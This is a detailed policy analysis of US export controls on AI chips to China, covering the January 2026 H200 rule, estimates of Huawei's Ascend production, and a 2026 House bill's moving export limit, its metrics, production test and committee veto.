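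The rule also caps the quantity. For each model of chip:

maximum exports to China = 50 percent × shipments of that model to US customers for use in the United States, since its launch

BIS counts both sides in total TPP, which is equivalent to counting chips as long as a chip model's specification stays the same. Exporters must also certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American orders and that military users will not get access.

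Under the cap, a chip that sold well in America two years ago keeps its large allowance even if nobody there buys it now. A chip designed only for China, like the H800, has an allowance of zero, which removes much of the reason to design one. Each model has its own allowance, and there is no limit on the total. Moolenaar's cap would instead have limited the total and left the mix of chips to the market.

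*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates the allowance from Nvidia's sales of about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025. The United States has roughly 85 percent of the world's AI computing power outside China, so CNAS assumes that American customers bought 85 percent of the H200s, or 1.7 million. The allowance is half of that, or 850,000. Adding the MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200 equivalents. If the government also licensed the H100 and the other chips under the thresholds, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS expects approvals only for the H200 and MI325X, because they are the only eligible chips covered by the 25 percent tariff through which the government collects its share.

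Other estimates are similar. McGuire puts the H200 allowance at about 1 million, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives a range of 787,000 to 1 million. Estimates of the allowance's growth differ more. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, IAPS, another think tank, expects it to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter, which would require 300,000 American sales a quarter. But the Institute for Progress counts only 23,000 H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2025, because buyers had moved on to Blackwell. At that rate, the allowance would grow by less than 12,000 a quarter.

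### How much computing power a million H200s would add

McGuire calculates that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent over what it would install using only its own chips. This implies a baseline equivalent to 400,000 H200s, which excludes smuggled chips and everything China had already installed. The increase in China's total stock of computing power would therefore be much smaller than 250 percent.

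The result depends heavily on Chinese production, for which estimates vary:

| Source of the production estimate | China's yearly output (H200 equivalents) | Increase from 1 million H200s |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, low end | 227,000 | 440% |
| CNAS | 390,000 | 256% |
| McGuire, implied | 400,000 | 250% |
| IAPS, high end | 606,000 | 165% |

The CNAS figure averages two very different estimates. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make only 300,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, because the company could not get enough high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg reported 600,000, plus 100,000 of the 910D. CNAS counts a 910C as about three-quarters of an H200.

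At that rate, two million of the White House's "few million" 910Cs would equal about 1.5 million H200s, and a million H200s from the US would add about 66 percent to that. Officials who expected this could reasonably see the H200 as a modest addition to what China would have anyway. Moolenaar and McGuire expected far lower production, so for them the same sale would more than triple China's new computing power. The think tank estimates all support Moolenaar and McGuire, but they all depend on the memory shortage, and CNAS cautions that production could be significantly higher if China solved it.

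The allowance was also large compared with the limit in Moolenaar's August letter. If the world had 15 million H100 equivalents and the United States had about three-quarters of them, 10 percent of the American total was roughly 1.1 million. H200 and MI325X sales up to the January cap would have used four-fifths of that before BIS counted any Chinese chips.

### Extending the rule to newer chips

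McGuire was more concerned about the precedent. The rule contains no automatic increase, but its reasoning that China may buy an older chip in proportion to American sales could also apply to newer chips as they age. McGuire applied the formula to the GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, and calculated that China could buy 2.5 million of them in 2027, half of American sales. That would raise the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent.

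The arithmetic holds even if Chinese production grows quickly. By the conversion in the CSIS paper, a GB300 is worth about 3.8 H100s, so 2.5 million of them equal 9.5 million H100s. That would be ten times China's own output even if China made 950,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, more than twice what CNAS expects for 2026. If Huawei instead made two million 910Cs, in line with the White House's higher estimate, it would be about six times that output.

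BIS would have to write a new rule before allowing GB300 sales to China, because the chip has a TPP of about 60,000, nearly three times the January threshold. IAPS notes that no law prevented BIS from writing one. CNAS considers what would happen if the government left the limits unchanged. If American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead widens and the H200 sales matter less over time, though CNAS still considers them harmful. On this view, the main risk of the January rule is that later rules will loosen the limits further.

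Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the government made these changes without settling whether it wanted to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded to the changes on 21 January by approving the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review such sales.

Sales were slow to start. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, at least twice the allowance, but the Chinese government told them to buy only when necessary and held up imports. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March, according to the Institute for Progress. The company then stopped production to wait for Chinese approvals and used the factory capacity to make Rubin chips for American customers. In mid-March Huang announced that Nvidia had received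 the approvals and would restart production.

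## April 2026: what the bill would have the government measure and publish

Before Commerce could set a moving limit, it would have to estimate what China makes, how much Chinese buyers want and how much hardware they already have. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, Section 3 gives Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence a year to complete the first round:

| Deadline | Step | Who receives it |
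|---|---|---|
| 180 days after enactment | Performance metrics | The public, with a classified annex for Congress |
| 90 days after each update to the metrics | Report on China's and other adversaries' AI hardware | Four congressional committees |
| 365 days after enactment, then at least yearly | Export limit | Not specified |

If the first release of the metrics counts as an update, the first report is due by day 270. Commerce then has 95 days to set a limit based on it.

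The bill sets no clear schedule for reports after the first year. Reports are due only when the metrics change, but Section 3(a) sets no interval for updating them, and Section 3(d) bars Commerce from changing them until two years after the first report. Under a literal reading, Commerce could keep setting a new limit every year from old data. A more natural reading is that an "update" means new measurements on the same metrics, and that the yearly limit implies a yearly update. Congress could settle the question by adding "annually" to Section 3(a).

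### What the government would have to count

The metrics must cover the capability of individual Chinese-made chips, total production compared with demand, and the total hardware that is in countries of concern or belongs to entities of concern. The report to Congress is more detailed. For each metric, it must estimate the hardware that is:

- installed in each country of concern, by quarter, with domestic designs separate from imports;
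- installed elsewhere but owned or controlled by entities of concern;
- installed elsewhere, owned by others, and "legally available" to entities of concern through remote access.

The report must add these up and express the total as a percentage of the hardware in the United States. It must also compare the best hardware designed by an entity of concern with the state of the art.

Remote access is the hardest of these to define. "Legally available" could mean the chips that Chinese customers rent today, or all the chips that cloud companies could lawfully rent to them. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that Chinese companies rent chips in data centres as far apart as Southeast Asia and Virginia (Feith 2026). A rented chip in Virginia could count both as hardware available to an adversary and as American hardware. Chips that Chinese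 companies rent illegally would not appear in the report.

The bill also leaves "demand" undefined. For the H200 in early 2026, demand would be high if Commerce counted Chinese orders and much lower if it counted deliveries, which Beijing was holding up. Even current sales are uncertain. Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, but the company acknowledged that figures on Nvidia's share were hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

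### Problems with the three required metrics

Commerce must include "total processing power", "interconnect bandwidth" and "memory capacity bandwidth". The first is presumably TPP. The third merges two terms, memory bandwidth and memory capacity (how much data the memory holds).

Memory capacity and bandwidth can diverge widely in Huawei's current chips. The Ascend 910C and the newer 950PR both have 128 gigabytes of memory, but Epoch AI reports that the older chip has twice the bandwidth. The 950DT comes with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, and both versions have a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It has slightly less capacity than the larger 950DT but 20 percent more bandwidth, so a 10 percent margin would allow it based on capacity and exclude it based on bandwidth.

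Moolenaar's descriptions do not resolve this. His August 2025 letter, released by the House Select Committee on China, lists "memory bandwidth", while the committee's April 2026 press release refers to "memory capacity". The drafters may have left out an "and". A separate proposal for a yearly Commerce report on Chinese AI covers memory capacity and bandwidth as two specifications, according to CongressDocket's summary, *Report on artificial intelligence power of china*.

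Interconnect bandwidth has a clear unit, but the advertised figures are not comparable. Huawei advertises 2,000 gigabytes per second for the Ascend 950, and Nvidia advertises 1,800 for its Blackwell chips. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's figure is a speed that every chip in a 72-chip rack can sustain at once. Huawei's figure is how fast a chip can send data into a network shared by up to 8,192 chips, where traffic between distant chips may run into congestion.

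Published specifications also conflict. For the Siyuan 590, made by Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon, Epoch AI found one report of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second and others of 345 trillion 16-bit operations. The first figure gives a TPP of 4,096 and the second gives 5,520, which is 35 percent higher. That gap is more than three times the bill's 10 percent margin. Commerce could resolve the discrepancy by testing the chip.

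None of the required metrics reflects software, which determines how much of a chip's rated speed users get. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a run. Rated specifications therefore probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do. The bill lets Commerce add other metrics at the start, so the department could include tests on real AI workloads.

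### What would be public

According to the House Select Committee on China, the government would publicly release and regularly update metrics "on China's AI hardware capabilities." The trade publication MeriTalk took this to mean that the government would regularly publish how advanced China's hardware is, but the bill guarantees less than that.

A "metric" can mean a type of measurement, such as TPP, or a measured value, such as the TPP of Huawei's best chip. Much of the bill fits the first meaning, since Commerce can "add, modify, or remove" metrics and uses them to assess hardware. Under that meaning, Commerce could comply by publishing a list of definitions, most of which BIS already has. The classified annex suggests the second meaning, because a list of definitions would contain little secret information.

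The report containing the estimates would go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and the two intelligence committees. The bill does not require a public version. It also does not require Commerce to publish the export limit, although companies would need to know it to plan their products. Commerce could notify companies individually, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, but that would undercut the bill's stated aim of "business stability". The press release does not mention the classified annex or the report's restricted circulation.

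The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act, the other chip bill from the same day, is a more open model. It would require the State Department to post an unclassified report online, with any classified information in an optional annex.

Some of the evidence is worth keeping secret because it could show Beijing how American agencies learn about Chinese factories. But a published limit would still reveal part of the conclusion. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so if Commerce announced a limit of 8,800, Huawei could divide by 1.1 and infer that Washington believed the company was making the 950 in quantity.

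### How analysts estimate Chinese production

Cambricon's chips are easier to count than Huawei's because Cambricon is a listed company. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold across all products. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for other uses from the number sold, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Analysts have to estimate Huawei's production from the supply of components.

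Most AI chips combine logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Output depends on whichever runs out first:

chips made = the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable memory ÷ memory per chip)

An estimate of logic dies starts with factory capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026. The next step is the yield, or the share of dies that work. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a simple model of this is:

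yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

For example, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's phone dies, which measure 137 square millimetres each, work. The Ascend 950's dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, so at the same defect rate about 35 percent of them would work. If the phone yield were 80 percent instead, the Ascend yield would be about 52 percent, and the same wafers would produce nearly 50 percent more working Ascend dies.

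SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity, so memory would be the tighter constraint. Epoch AI therefore built its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips from the memory available for each model:

| Model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
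| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile calculation is sensitive to errors in its inputs because the result is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's earlier chips would have used about 122 million, allowing for packaging losses. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks, the same arithmetic gives 150,000, and if it got 90 percent, 410,000.

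Estimates of smuggling are weaker still. Customs records help estimate declared imports, but smugglers hide or mislabel their goods. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that some analysts suspect of supplying China illegally. It treated revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte. If the real price was $30, the quantity smuggled was half the estimate, and if the extra revenue came from legal sales, none of it came from smuggled memory. Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

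Investigators can check some assumptions by taking chips apart, which is how TechInsights traced the 910C's parts to Taiwan and South Korea. But a teardown identifies the parts in one sample and cannot show how many chips a factory makes. It also has to be repeated as suppliers change. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If that is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

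### How far the estimates differ

The published figures for Huawei differ widely, even for 2025, a year that is already over. Commerce's is the one Kessler gave Congress, as Bloomberg Law reported. Epoch AI collected the others from the broker Bernstein and from SemiAnalysis before making its own estimate:

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
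| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |

Epoch AI suggests that Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely in China, while the others included those with Taiwanese logic dies. A fourfold difference in the totals could therefore come from definitions as much as from disagreement about the facts. The SCALE Act would require the government to distinguish the two kinds of chips, because it counts only hardware fabricated in China as "indigenous production".

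Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 Huawei 910C chips for 2026, carried by Gulf News in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, came from people familiar with the matter. A fuller version carried by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, adds that the projection counted dies already in stock and used Huawei's internal estimates of yield.

Estimates of total computing power also differ widely. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents converts to about 260,000 B300-equivalents, more than four times the low end of that range.

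The proposal in Moolenaar's August 2025 letter would have required intelligence assessments of at least medium confidence. The bill drops that condition and does not require error ranges, so Commerce could give Congress a single number without indicating how uncertain it is.

### Why Beijing might mislead the assessment

China could gain from an error in either direction. If Commerce overestimated Chinese production, the moving limit could rise and Chinese companies could apply for better American chips. A high estimate also supports the argument that export controls are futile, and high estimates of Huawei's output had already figured in the H200 decision. The effects of an overestimate could last, because Section 3(c) lets Commerce lower the limit only to address a specific national security threat.

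An underestimate of China's chip production would protect Huawei by keeping stronger American competitors out of its home market. It would also leave more room under the aggregate cap, which counts China's own chips. Beijing could not easily exaggerate production for the moving limit and hide it for the cap, because the same chips enter both calculations, but it could hide smuggled chips, which count only towards the cap.

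Feith thinks Chinese officials may be divided. Some may want to force Chinese AI companies to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Companies have commercial reasons to announce ambitious schedules, so Commerce would need evidence from factories and customers, not just Huawei's public statements.

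### Whether Commerce has the staff

The bill provides no money or staff for this work. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

The bureau then lost experienced people. A Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent and a fall of about 25 percent in licences processed. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She asked whether BIS could still meet its legal obligations with fewer staff, and requested its annual report to Congress for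 2024, which the law already requires. BIS is late with that report and may struggle to produce the much harder one the bill would require.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may get more money, but most of it would be for enforcement. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests 226 positions for export enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers. For fiscal 2027 it requested $450 million, up from $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). *More Guards, No Guides*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes that increase as almost entirely for enforcement. Agents who investigate smuggling would produce useful evidence for the assessment, but estimating yields and memory supply takes engineers and industry analysts.

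The intelligence agencies could supply some of that expertise, but it is unclear how much they help BIS now. Feith urged senators to find out whether BIS has the technical expertise and intelligence support it needs.

### Changing the metrics and the committee veto

Section 3(d) would let Commerce add, modify or remove metrics starting two years after the first report. Huawei plans to release a new generation of Ascend chips every year, so the original metrics would have to cover at least two generations. Commerce would have to give Congress 90 days' notice of any change to the metrics, justify it and explain how it would affect the export limits.

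During those 90 days, either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could block the modification or removal of a metric by objecting in writing that the change "would undermine the purposes of this Act". Neither could block the addition of a metric. If a chip has to pass on every metric, adding one can only make the limit stricter and removing one can only loosen it, so the veto would mainly guard against loosening.

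This veto is probably unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service suspended his deportation under a power Congress had given the Attorney General. The same law allowed either house of Congress to cancel a suspension by its own resolution, and the House cancelled Chadha's. The Court struck down that provision 7–2. The majority reasoned that the resolution was legislation because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires both houses to pass legislation and present it to the President.

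A committee objection under Section 3(d) would involve even fewer members than the House resolution in *Chadha*. It would also have legal effects outside Congress by stopping the Secretary from changing a rule on what companies may sell. One could defend it as a condition on a power that Congress did not have to grant. Justice White made a related argument in his *Chadha* dissent, that if Congress can delegate lawmaking power to agencies, it can also keep a check on how they use it, but the majority rejected that view.

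The veto might still work in practice. Congress has continued to pass committee vetoes since 1983, and agencies often respect them, even when the President has declared them invalid, because the agencies depend on the committees' goodwill. The Foreign Affairs and Banking committees oversee BIS and write the laws it enforces.

If a court struck down the veto, the 90-day notice could probably stand, since the *Chadha* majority accepted rules that make the executive report a decision and wait. Whether Commerce kept its power to change the metrics would depend on whether Congress would have passed the rest of the law without the veto, the test the Supreme Court set in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). If Congress would not have, Commerce could lose the power, and the original metrics would stay until Congress passed another law. The drafters could avoid this by replacing the committee objection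 with a joint resolution of disapproval, which both houses must pass and the President can veto.

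## April 2026: how the moving limit would be calculated

Each year, under section 3(c)(1) of the bill, Commerce would turn its estimates of Chinese production into an export limit. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives has five steps:

1. List the AI chips that entities of concern make in "sustained serial production", leaving out prototypes and small demonstration runs.
2. Keep only the chips whose output could meet at least 25 percent of annual demand for AI hardware among all entities of concern. This is the production test.
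3. Pick the most capable chip that remains.
4. Set the limit at no more than 110 percent of that chip's performance.
5. Apply a policy of denial to everything above the limit, whether a company wants to ship the hardware or rent it out over a network.

If no chip passes the production test, the policy of denial covers all AI hardware, including chips weaker than China's own.

As a formula, the limit is:

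export limit ≤ 1.10 × performance of the best Chinese chip that passes the production test

The "≤" matters because 110 percent is only a maximum. Commerce could set the limit at 100 percent or 50 percent and still comply.

In its press release, the House Select Committee on China correctly describes the limit as "up to 110 percent of the performance" of the best Chinese chip. MeriTalk mistakenly reported that American companies could sell chips "up to 110% more powerful" than China's. If the best Chinese chip has a TPP of 10,000, the committee's wording would allow a TPP of up to 11,000, while MeriTalk's would allow up to 21,000.

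### The limit with Huawei's current chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950PR are the most likely chips to set the limit. Together they make up nearly four-fifths of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The 950DT, a version of the 950PR with faster memory, makes up the rest.

Published figures for the 910C's computing power differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 12,480. A technical paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), implies a TPP of 12,032. It reports that each chip processed 5,655 input tokens per second, or 3.76 for every trillion operations per second of rated speed. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rated speed of about 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The calculations below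 use 12,480.

For interconnect bandwidth, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, gives the 950 series 2,000 gigabytes per second and describes this as 2.5 times the 910C's, which puts the 910C at 800. The reference page *Ascend 910* has more exact figures for the 950 series from a Huawei white paper. It lists several versions of each chip, and the table uses the fastest:

| Measure | 910C | Limit | 950PR | Limit | 950DT | Limit |
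|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,480 | 13,728 | 7,776 | 8,554 | 8,752 | 9,627 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 3,520 | 1,600 | 1,760 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 800 | 880 | 2,016 | 2,218 | 2,016 | 2,218 |

Four Nvidia chips show what these limits would mean. The B200 is a leading Blackwell-generation data centre chip. The RTX Pro 6000 is a smaller Blackwell chip with cheaper memory and no dedicated high-speed link to other chips.

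| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Over the 910C limit on | Over the 950PR limit on | Over the 950DT limit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Memory, interconnect | Memory | Nothing |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | All three | TPP, memory | TPP, memory |
| B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | All three | TPP, memory | TPP, memory |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 128 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

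If a chip has to stay under the limit on every measure, the H200 fails in all three cases. That would reverse the January 2026 rule, which opened H200 sales to case-by-case review. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) similarly gives the H200 about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Under MeriTalk's reading, which sets the limits at 2.1 times the 910C's performance, the H200 would pass on all three measures.

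The H20 passes on TPP, with less than a fifth of the 910C's computing power, but its memory bandwidth is too high for a limit based on either the 910C or the 950PR. The RTX Pro 6000 meets every limit, even though it belongs to the generation that President Trump has said China should not get, because the bill regulates performance regardless of a chip's generation. Epoch AI considers it the closest Nvidia equivalent to the 950PR.

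Some of the margins are tiny. The H20 and H200 exceed the interconnect limit set by the 910C by about 2 percent, so a small change in how Commerce counts a chip's connections could reverse the result. If the bill's garbled phrase "memory capacity bandwidth" includes capacity, the 128 gigabytes of the 910C or 950PR would set a limit of 140.8 gigabytes, just below the H200's 141.

### How the margin would work in practice

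The 10 percent margin applies to rated performance, and Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, although it has almost 80 percent of the H100's TPP. An Nvidia chip at the 910C limit, a TPP of 13,728, would have 87 percent of the H100's TPP. If it used its computing power as efficiently as the H100, it would outperform the 910C by about 45 percent (0.87 ÷ 0.60 = 1.45).

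Huawei's planned chips would raise the limit quickly. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, should double the 950's computing power and memory bandwidth. The 960's planned speed of 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second would give a TPP of 16,000 and a limit of 17,600. Doubling the 950DT's memory bandwidth would give a bandwidth limit of 8,800 gigabytes per second. The H200 would then pass on every measure, but the B200 would still fail on TPP. In September 2026 Huawei scheduled the first version of the 960 for early 2027, but it would not affect the limit until it passed the production test.

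The Ascend 970, planned for 2028, would double computing power again and raise the TPP limit to about 35,200. The B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Trump declined to let Nvidia sell to China in 2025, would fall under that limit. The Institute for Progress describes the B30A as roughly half a B300, which gives it a TPP of about 27,000. Nvidia expects to be selling much faster chips by then, so the gap between the best American chip and the best one China could buy could keep growing even if the limit rose every year.

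### Which chip is the most capable?

The bill has no rule for ranking chips that lead on different measures. The 910C has about 43 percent more computing power than the 950DT, but the 950DT has 25 percent more memory bandwidth and 2.5 times the interconnect bandwidth. If both passed the production test and Commerce ranked them by TPP, the 910C would set the limit and the H20 would fail. Ranking them by either kind of bandwidth would make the 950DT the limit, and the H20 would pass.

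Commerce might avoid the choice by taking the best Chinese result on each measure. The limits would then be a TPP of 13,728, a memory bandwidth of 4,400 and an interconnect bandwidth of 2,218. An American company could sell a chip that matched the 910C's computing power and the 950DT's memory and interconnect bandwidth, a combination that Huawei does not offer. This approach also fits poorly with the bill's wording, which refers to "the most capable AI hardware item" in the singular.

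The bill also has no rule for combining measures when Commerce tests an American chip. The most natural reading is that the chip must pass on each measure, because Commerce must express the limit "in terms of the metrics". But the drafters wrote "for each metric" in the aggregate cap and not in the moving limit, so Commerce could argue that a combined score is enough.

The choice of score could decide whether the H200 passes. Compared with the 950DT, the H200 has 1.81 times the TPP, 1.20 times the memory bandwidth and 0.45 times the interconnect bandwidth. The ordinary average of these ratios is 1.15, so the H200 would fail. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three ratios and takes the cube root, is 0.99, so it would pass. Engineers often use the geometric mean to combine performance ratios, and Commerce could defend either method.

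TPP is also an imperfect measure because it treats work at different bit lengths as interchangeable. The Institute for Progress lists the B300 and B200 at the same 8-bit speed, but the B300 is 50 percent faster at 4 bits, so its TPP is 50 percent higher. The institute's industry contacts told it in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training. The two chips would have been equally fast for a company training at 8 bits. The effect is small for Chinese chips, since the 950PR's TPP is between about 7,100 and 7,800 at every bit length.

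### Whole systems as "AI hardware items"

The bill's definition of AI hardware includes computers and electronic assemblies, so the most capable "item" could be a whole system. Xu gives up to 300,000 trillion operations per second for the 384-chip system behind Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Nvidia's Blackwell-based NVL72, at 180,000, would then be well within the limit.

The production test would probably prevent this, but only narrowly. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to *Ascend 910*. The roughly 700 systems added that year contain up to 270,000 chips. That is 18 percent of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects for 2026, or about 24 percent of their computing power. Demand is higher than Huawei's output, so the true share would be lower.

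The drafters probably meant single chips, since they asked Commerce to measure "individual chip capabilities". But they added "or where applicable aggregated". Limiting the comparison to chips of the same kind or systems of the same size would remove the problem.

### The H20 may be outside the bill

The moving limit would probably not apply to the H20, the chip that prompted Moolenaar to propose it. The bill covers chips in category 3A090, and the H20 falls just below that category's October 2023 thresholds.

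A board with several H20s is harder to assess. CSET explains that BIS adds up the performance of chips on a shared circuit board so that companies cannot split one powerful chip into several weak ones. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of about 18,900. But Nvidia sold eight-chip H20 servers in China without licences until April 2025, which suggests that BIS assessed each chip separately.

The licence requirement of April 2025 did not move the H20 into category 3A090, so Commerce could keep licensing H20 sales under its existing powers even in a year when the bill required it to deny all licences for AI hardware. A Chinese company might then be able to buy an H20, which has 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but not an RTX Pro 6000, which has 1,600. To prevent that, Commerce would have to use its power under the bill to designate the H20, or all chips with high memory bandwidth,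 as AI hardware.

### The production test

A chip passes the production test if:

annual output of the chip ÷ annual demand among entities of concern ≥ 0.25

The test applies to each chip model separately, which makes it much stricter than a test of China's total output. Feith cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei's 2026 output. If Chinese companies acquired 320,000 B300-equivalents that year from all sources, including imports and smuggling, a chip model would need an output of 80,000 to pass.

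At the low end of the range, Huawei's entire output is too small. At the high end, Huawei supplies half of what Chinese companies acquire, but no single chip passes if Huawei divides production as Epoch AI expects. The 950PR would account for about 69,000 B300-equivalents, the 910C for 62,000 and the 950DT for 29,000. Commerce would then have to refuse all AI hardware. With Epoch AI's higher total of about 260,000, the 950PR and 910C reach roughly 112,000 and 100,000, and both pass.

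The result also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates give these shares of Huawei's output:

| Chip | Output in 2026 | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 910C | 430,000 | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Under the bill, Commerce would use its latest assessment to estimate demand, but the bill does not specify a unit. If demand equalled Huawei's output, the 950DT would not qualify when measured by number of chips or computing power, but it would qualify when measured by memory bandwidth. Commerce could then use either the 950DT or the 910C to set the limit, and the H20 would be within the limit if Commerce chose the 950DT.

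#### Unmet demand

Actual demand is higher than Huawei's output. Chinese companies also buy from other suppliers, and many want more chips than they can get. In September 2026, Huawei cited high domestic demand as the reason it would not expand fully into foreign markets. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, and Feith writes that none had arrived as of April.

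Adding 2 million H200s to Huawei's 1.5 million chips brings demand to 3.5 million. The 950PR's share then falls from 50 to 21 percent, and no Huawei chip passes. Measured by computing power, the 950PR's share falls to 13 percent. The result could therefore be a limit based on a Huawei chip or a ban on all AI hardware, depending on whether Commerce counts orders or deliveries.

In economics, demand ordinarily means what buyers would purchase at a given price, which favours including at least some unmet orders. However, companies that expect a shortage may order more than they need. Some companies also rent chips abroad because they cannot buy them at home, but elsewhere the bill refers to the demand of entities "who purchase AI hardware", which suggests that Commerce should leave rentals out.

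Counting unmet demand would make the test harder to pass over time. McGuire argues that China's need for computing power is growing exponentially while its production grows roughly linearly. If so, even a chip whose output rose every year could fall below 25 percent.

Counting only deliveries has a different problem, because American exports would then raise measured demand. Suppose Huawei sells 1.5 million chips and American companies sell another 1.5 million below the limit. The 950PR then has exactly a quarter of the market. If American companies sell any more, the 950PR fails the test, and Commerce must refuse all AI hardware the following year. The bill aims to crowd out Chinese chips, but under this measure, doing so would trigger a ban that returned the market to Huawei.

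#### Versions of the same chip

The bill does not define what makes two chips the same "item". *Ascend 910* lists two versions of the 950PR, one with 28 of the cores that do most of the computing and one with 32. The 950DT comes with three core counts and two memory sizes. Treating every version as a separate item would make the 25 percent share much harder to reach.

Commerce could instead treat all 950s as one item, because they use the same logic die. Together they would make up 71 percent of Huawei's chips in 2026. The fastest version could then set the limit even if Huawei made few chips of that version. This would raise the memory limit from the 950PR's 1,760 gigabytes per second to the 950DT's 4,400. It would be better to group versions for the production test but take the performance figure from a version that Huawei makes in large numbers.

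### Chinese chips with Taiwanese dies

The bill defines "indigenous production" as hardware designed by an entity of concern and physically fabricated in China. It excludes hardware that such an entity designs but has fabricated outside all countries of concern, so a Huawei chip made entirely in Taiwan does not count. The 910C is harder to classify because Huawei has used logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan and assembled the chips in China.

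Reports disagree about where the 910C's dies come from. TrendForce cites an EE Times China report that SMIC makes the 910C on its own production lines. Tom's Hardware cites SemiAnalysis' finding that SMIC can make the dies but the vast majority of those Huawei used came from TSMC. The TechInsights teardown supports the second account for at least some chips.

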